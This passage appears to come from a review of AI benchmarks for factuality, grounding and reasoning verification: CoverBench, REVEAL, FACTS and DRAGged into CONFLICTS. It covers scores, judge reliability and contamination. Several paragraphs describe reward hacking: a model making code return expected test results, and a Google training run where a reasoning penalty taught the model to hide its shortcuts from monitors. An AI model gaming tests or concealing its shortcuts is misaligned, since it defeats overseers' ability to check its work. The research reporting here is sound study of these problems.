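Random guessing on CoverBench gives a macro-F1 of about 50, and models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did no better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 68.9, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 62.1. GPT-4o scored 66.5, but the researchers considered its result unreliable because it had helped produce the false claims.

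Seo and colleagues reviewed 265 CoverBench claims in 2025, removed 27 as ambiguous and corrected the labels of some others. On this cleaned subset, OpenAI's o1 scored 75.1 when given nine worked examples. MiniCheck, a small model built for checking claims, scored 59.3, although it came close to o1 on simpler datasets.

In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) had a small open model, Gemma 3 27B, split each claim into simple parts and check them separately. With the original texts, it reached a macro-F1 of 71.2 and an accuracy of 72.9 per cent. They also report higher scores, up to a macro-F1 of 85.8, but only after removing 73 claims on which the three models they were testing had all disagreed with the label. Removing 73 wrong answers from 733 claims would by itself raise accuracy from 72.9 to 81.0 per cent, almost exactly the improvement they found for Gemma with the original texts.

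Eldifrawi and colleagues defend the removals by citing newer evidence from the web. Human annotators usually preferred this evidence in a sample of 100 disputed items from three datasets. But a CoverBench label records whether a claim agrees with the text supplied with it, so newer evidence cannot show that the label is wrong. The 71.2 is the fairer figure to compare with the scores from 2024. Neither o1 nor Gemma 3 is among the strongest models of late 2026, so these results are poor evidence of how difficult CoverBench still is.

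### Human labels and faithfulness

REVEAL relies on human labels throughout, but this need not conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 rule against using human judgements to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and colleagues do not present REVEAL as a test of faithfulness, and people can check a step against a passage without seeing the model's inner process. This comparison is an interpretation of the two papers.

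Checking a reasoning chain for correctness works on closed models and shows where the chain went wrong. A correct chain can also justify an answer regardless of how the model produced it, just as a proof is valid no matter how its author found it. Someone who only needs to know whether spiders have more legs than ants can check the leg counts and ignore how the model works.

Checking reasoning steps can also improve training. When Pham and colleagues rewarded a small model only for right answers, its answers improved, but the share of its steps that an automatic judge accepted fell from 67.7 to 63.6 per cent. Adding a reward for supported steps raised that share to 74.6 per cent and improved the answers a little more.

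People can disagree when they check reasoning steps, however. Agreement between REVEAL's annotators was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers moved 18 per cent of the chains into a separate set because fewer than three of the five annotators had agreed on at least one step. In about a quarter of the disputed factual steps, it was unclear how much general knowledge to assume, and 42 per cent of the disputed logical steps involved calculations or units. REVEAL's main set therefore leaves out many of the steps that people find hardest to judge.

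The bigger drawback is that a correct chain may not show why the model gave its answer. This matters to anyone who wants to predict what the model will do next or find out whether it is taking shortcuts. For example, a model asked to write a program might make it return the expected test results instead of solving the problem. If the model never mentions this in its chain, a verifier has no step to reject.

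In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and did not feed into any released model, so the figures do not show how often Google's products hide shortcuts.

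The result also points to a risk of using verifiers in training. Rewarding a model for well-supported steps could teach it to reason better, or only to write steps that a verifier will accept. Pham and colleagues got better answers in their experiment, which is some evidence of better reasoning, but they did not test whether the chains reflected how the model reached its answers.

Some researchers have started to look for errors inside the model instead of in its text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a verifier that uses a trace of the model's internal computation to predict whether a step is correct. The traces contained signs of errors, but the signs differed between kinds of task. Although the verifier uses the model's internal computation, it does not check whether the written step describes what the model did.

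## Grounding and factuality: the FACTS benchmarks

FACTS is a series of benchmarks from Google in which a language model, called a judge model, decides whether each answer from another model passes.

The first of these benchmarks, FACTS Grounding, gives a model a document and tests whether the document supports every claim in the model's response. A grounded response can still be false, as when a summary repeats an overstated profit figure from a company's report. Google DeepMind (2024) opened a public leaderboard for the benchmark in December 2024, and Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) described the method a month later in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. They credit Jacovi, Andrew Wang, Chris Alberti, Jon Lipovetz and Michelle Liu with designing and running the experiments.

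### How a response passes

Each item combines a document from the web, a request about it and an instruction to answer using only that document. In one, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what they mean for the people who now do the job. Hired annotators wrote the requests, which cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. They avoided requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. The documents can be as long as 32,000 tokens but average 2,500, shorter than the texts in CoverBench. The researchers published 860 items and kept 859 private.

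A single unsupported claim fails the whole response, much as one bad step fails a reasoning chain in REVEAL. Longer responses are therefore more likely to fail, which rewards models for saying very little. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges", and the answer would count as grounded. The judges therefore also check whether a response properly addresses the request, and one that doesn't counts as a failure even if it is fully grounded. A response is ineligible only if all three judges agree, so the check removes only the worst evasions. The check still changed which model first led the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest before the check, with 85.8, but fell to 82.9. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell only from 85.6 to 83.6 and took first place.

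The three judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a model's score was the average of the pass rates they gave it. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own responses, by 3.23 per cent on average in this experiment. The judges differed much more in strictness. On the public items, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 70.2 per cent of the responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, while GPT-4o passed 49.8 per cent. A FACTS Grounding score by itself is therefore a poor measure of how often a model's responses are grounded, and is more useful for comparing models that had the same judges.

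### From one benchmark to four

In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) presented a larger set of tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. It keeps the items from FACTS Grounding, replaces the judges and adds three parts.

FACTS Parametric contains short questions that a model must answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of the American television series *The Rockford Files*. In FACTS Search, every model has the same web search tool and must answer questions that usually take several steps, such as finding the sum of three unnamed boxers' birth years. FACTS Multimodal contains questions about images. Annotators listed the essential facts for each question, and a response must cover them and contain no contradictions. One response about a mural of the alphabet covered all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white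 text on the mural, when the signature was black text below the mural.

The overall score is the average accuracy across the four parts. Gemini 3 Pro led the first 15 models with 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. But on grounding alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2, and Gemini 3 Pro came fourth with 69.0. No model scored above 46.9 on images. In the terms of the 2021 trust paper, the four parts are different contracts, so an average that includes trivia and images is of little use to someone who wants a reliable summary of a lease. Cheng and colleagues say that the separate scores are more informative, and they offer the average to make comparison easier.

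Accuracy also rewards guessing, as they acknowledge. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o4 mini beat GPT-5 mini by 20.4 to 16.0, but it declined to answer only 10.5 per cent of the questions, while GPT-5 mini declined 67.6 per cent. Out of 100 questions, o4 mini therefore gave about 20 right answers and 69 wrong ones, while GPT-5 mini gave about 16 of each. GPT-5 mini would be the safer choice for anyone who can't check the answers. The paper also reports accuracy on attempted questions, which shows this difference, but that figure does not count towards the overall score.

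By late March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led overall with 67.7 and GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.2, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher overall in December, with 68.8, so that result had probably changed or was no longer on the leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro still led on images, with 46.9. Developers have released stronger models since then.

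### How often the judges are wrong

The new judges for grounding are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with a slightly reworded prompt. Cheng and colleagues chose them by comparing several models' judgments with human ratings of 320 responses. They report only rates, but the rates are consistent with 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded responses, which makes it possible to calculate the number of mistakes.

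For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83.33 per cent of the grounded responses, or 210 of 252, and wrongly failed the other 42. Of the responses it passed, 85.71 per cent were grounded, so it must have passed 245 in total, including 35 ungrounded ones. It correctly failed the other 33 ungrounded responses. All the counts in this table are derived this way, and the last row is a hypothetical judge added for comparison.

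| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 | 75.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 | 71.6 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 | 0 | 78.8 | 44.1 |

Accuracy is misleading here because most of the responses were grounded. A judge that passed every response would be right almost 79 per cent of the time, more often than either of the chosen judges, but it would never catch an unsupported claim. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the judges tested, yet it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses.

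The judge that passes everything gets an F1 of 88 on grounded responses and zero on ungrounded ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 44. Cheng and colleagues don't explain why they selected judges by macro-F1, but presumably they did so because it gives such judges a low score.

The new judges are better by this measure, but they still make many mistakes. GPT-5 failed 115 responses, and the human raters considered 69 of those grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 75, of which the raters considered 42 grounded. So on this set, when either judge fails a response, it is wrong more often than right. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes by the human raters.

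These errors also narrow the gaps between models' scores. If the judges made errors at the same rates for every model, a model whose responses were always grounded would score about 78, the average of the two judges' pass rates for grounded responses, and one whose responses were never grounded would score about 42. A real difference of ten points between two models would then appear as less than four.

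The judges' error rates can't be the same for every model, since o4 mini scored only 29.3 on grounding. The eligibility check explains some of that low score, and the judges may catch responses with several unsupported claims more easily. Still, GPT-5.2's 76.2 may be close to the highest score these judges would give, and their errors could account for a lead of a few points. The ranking could also be wrong if a judge is stricter with one model's writing style than another's.

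Cheng and colleagues use two judges for the same reason as before, to reduce the bias of models towards their own responses. But Claude is no longer a judge, so only Google and OpenAI have a model on the panel. Their models took the top four places on grounding in the first results, though they may just have been better at the task.

### Google's role

Google built the FACTS benchmarks, and its own models led them at launch in both 2024 and 2025. The main safeguard is that Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, runs the tests. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle also owns the private items and hosts the results. But Google owns Kaggle, which VentureBeat describes as the company's data science unit. Outsiders can run the public items themselves, but they have to trust Google to keep the private items away from the people who train Gemini.

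Gemini models are also the only judges for FACTS Parametric and FACTS Search. This is less worrying than it would be for grounding, because the judge only has to compare a short answer with a known one. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, and found that it ranked the models in the same order.

The way the researchers selected questions could have helped or hurt Gemini. For FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the answers using web search. The researchers then kept only the questions that five open-weight models all got wrong, and human annotators checked the answers. They used open-weight models so the filter would not target any ranked model. However, annotators discarded questions whose proposed answers were wrong and had no simple correction, which may have removed some that Gemini finds difficult.

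For FACTS Search, the researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. They also made two of the four groups of questions harder by removing questions that a Gemini model could answer with search. This filtering probably made the test harder for Gemini than for its competitors, yet Gemini 3 Pro still led with 83.8, ahead of GPT-5 with 77.7.

GPT-5.2 led on grounding in March 2026, so the test does not always favour Google. Having an independent organisation hold the private items and run the tests would be a stronger safeguard, because extrinsic trust in a model depends on trust in whoever evaluates it.

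### Private questions and public facts

The FACTS benchmarks do not entirely follow the advice in Jacovi's 2023 paper on contamination. Crawlers cannot reach the private questions, but Kaggle has to send them to closed models through the companies' APIs. All 15 models in the first overall results were closed, and GPT-5 also receives the private documents whenever it judges grounding. By the 2023 paper's standard, these items stay private only if the companies agree not to train on them.

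Comparing a model's scores on the public and private items can help detect leaks, since training on the public items should raise only the public score. But the two scores can differ without a leak. In the first FACTS Grounding results, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 77.5 on the public items and 70.9 on the private ones, before any developer could have trained on the public items. A gap would therefore have to be larger than that, or grow over time, to be good evidence of a leak.

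The documents in FACTS Grounding came from the web, so models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues offer three arguments for why the test is still useful:

1. The requests are new, and people often ask models new questions about old documents.
2. The test measures whether a model keeps to the document, which its initial training on web text does not directly teach.
3. All the leading models train on large amounts of web data, so the comparison stays fair.

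The first argument is convincing because remembering a document does not tell a model what the user will ask about it. The third is weaker because companies train on different data, which Cheng and colleagues give as the reason they could not guarantee that the questions in FACTS Search would be new to every model.

FACTS Parametric seems to contradict the 2023 advice more directly. The earlier paper recommended avoiding items whose solutions are already online, while FACTS Parametric requires every answer to appear in Wikipedia. This requirement is reasonable because the test measures what a model retains from training, which can only include facts that were in its training data. Training on Wikipedia therefore doesn't contaminate the test, but training on the test's own questions and answers would.

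The same defence does not work for FACTS Search, which also takes many of its questions from Wikipedia. A model that has memorised an answer can give it without searching. Removing the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory makes this less likely, but other models may have memorised different facts. A model could also find the published questions and answers while searching, as agents did with the medical benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied.

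### When sources disagree

In FACTS Grounding, a model usually has one document to follow, but a model that searches the web may find several that contradict one another. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. They collected 458 questions with an average of about nine search results each. Two annotators with expertise in linguistics independently labelled each set of results and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the labels.

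| Relation between the sources | Example | What the response should do | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the *Titanic* set sail? | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarise the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
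| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the most recent figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false source | 5 |

A response can be fully grounded and still handle a conflict between sources badly. The fifth season of *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017, but one source gave the premiere date as 30 May, when the last episode aired. One response stated both dates as facts and cited a source for each, so every sentence had support but the reader could not tell which date was right.

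Cattan and colleagues tested five models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. With an ordinary prompt, between 90.5 and 98.5 per cent of the factual sentences were grounded, but only 59.4 to 68.3 per cent of the responses handled the sources appropriately. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the best result, but it responded appropriately to only 36.2 per cent of the questions with conflicting opinions or research. On these questions, models often gave only one side or strongly favoured one.

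Telling the models the type of conflict raised the share of appropriate responses by an average of 24 percentage points. Gemini's share on conflicting opinions rose to 87.9 per cent. This suggests that the models can write suitable responses but often fail to recognise the type of conflict. When the researchers asked models to name the type, the best one was right only 65.3 per cent of the time.

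Prompting a model to name the type of conflict before answering gave a smaller average gain of nine points. Gemini improved to 73.3 per cent on conflicting opinions but fell from 78.4 to 74.7 per cent when there was no conflict, perhaps because the prompt led it to look for disagreement.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge in this study, and it agreed with human judgements on 89 per cent of 100 responses. The judge marks each response according to the labelled type of conflict, so telling a model the type also gives it a clue about how the judge will mark its response, which may explain some of the 24-point gain.

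The benchmark also depends on the researchers' views about what makes a good response. They ask for a neutral summary both when people disagree about whether humans are fundamentally good and when studies disagree about whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. Neutrality suits the first question, but on the second it could give a small, badly designed study the same standing as several large trials. A response that explained which evidence was stronger would be more useful to a reader deciding whether to take the drug.
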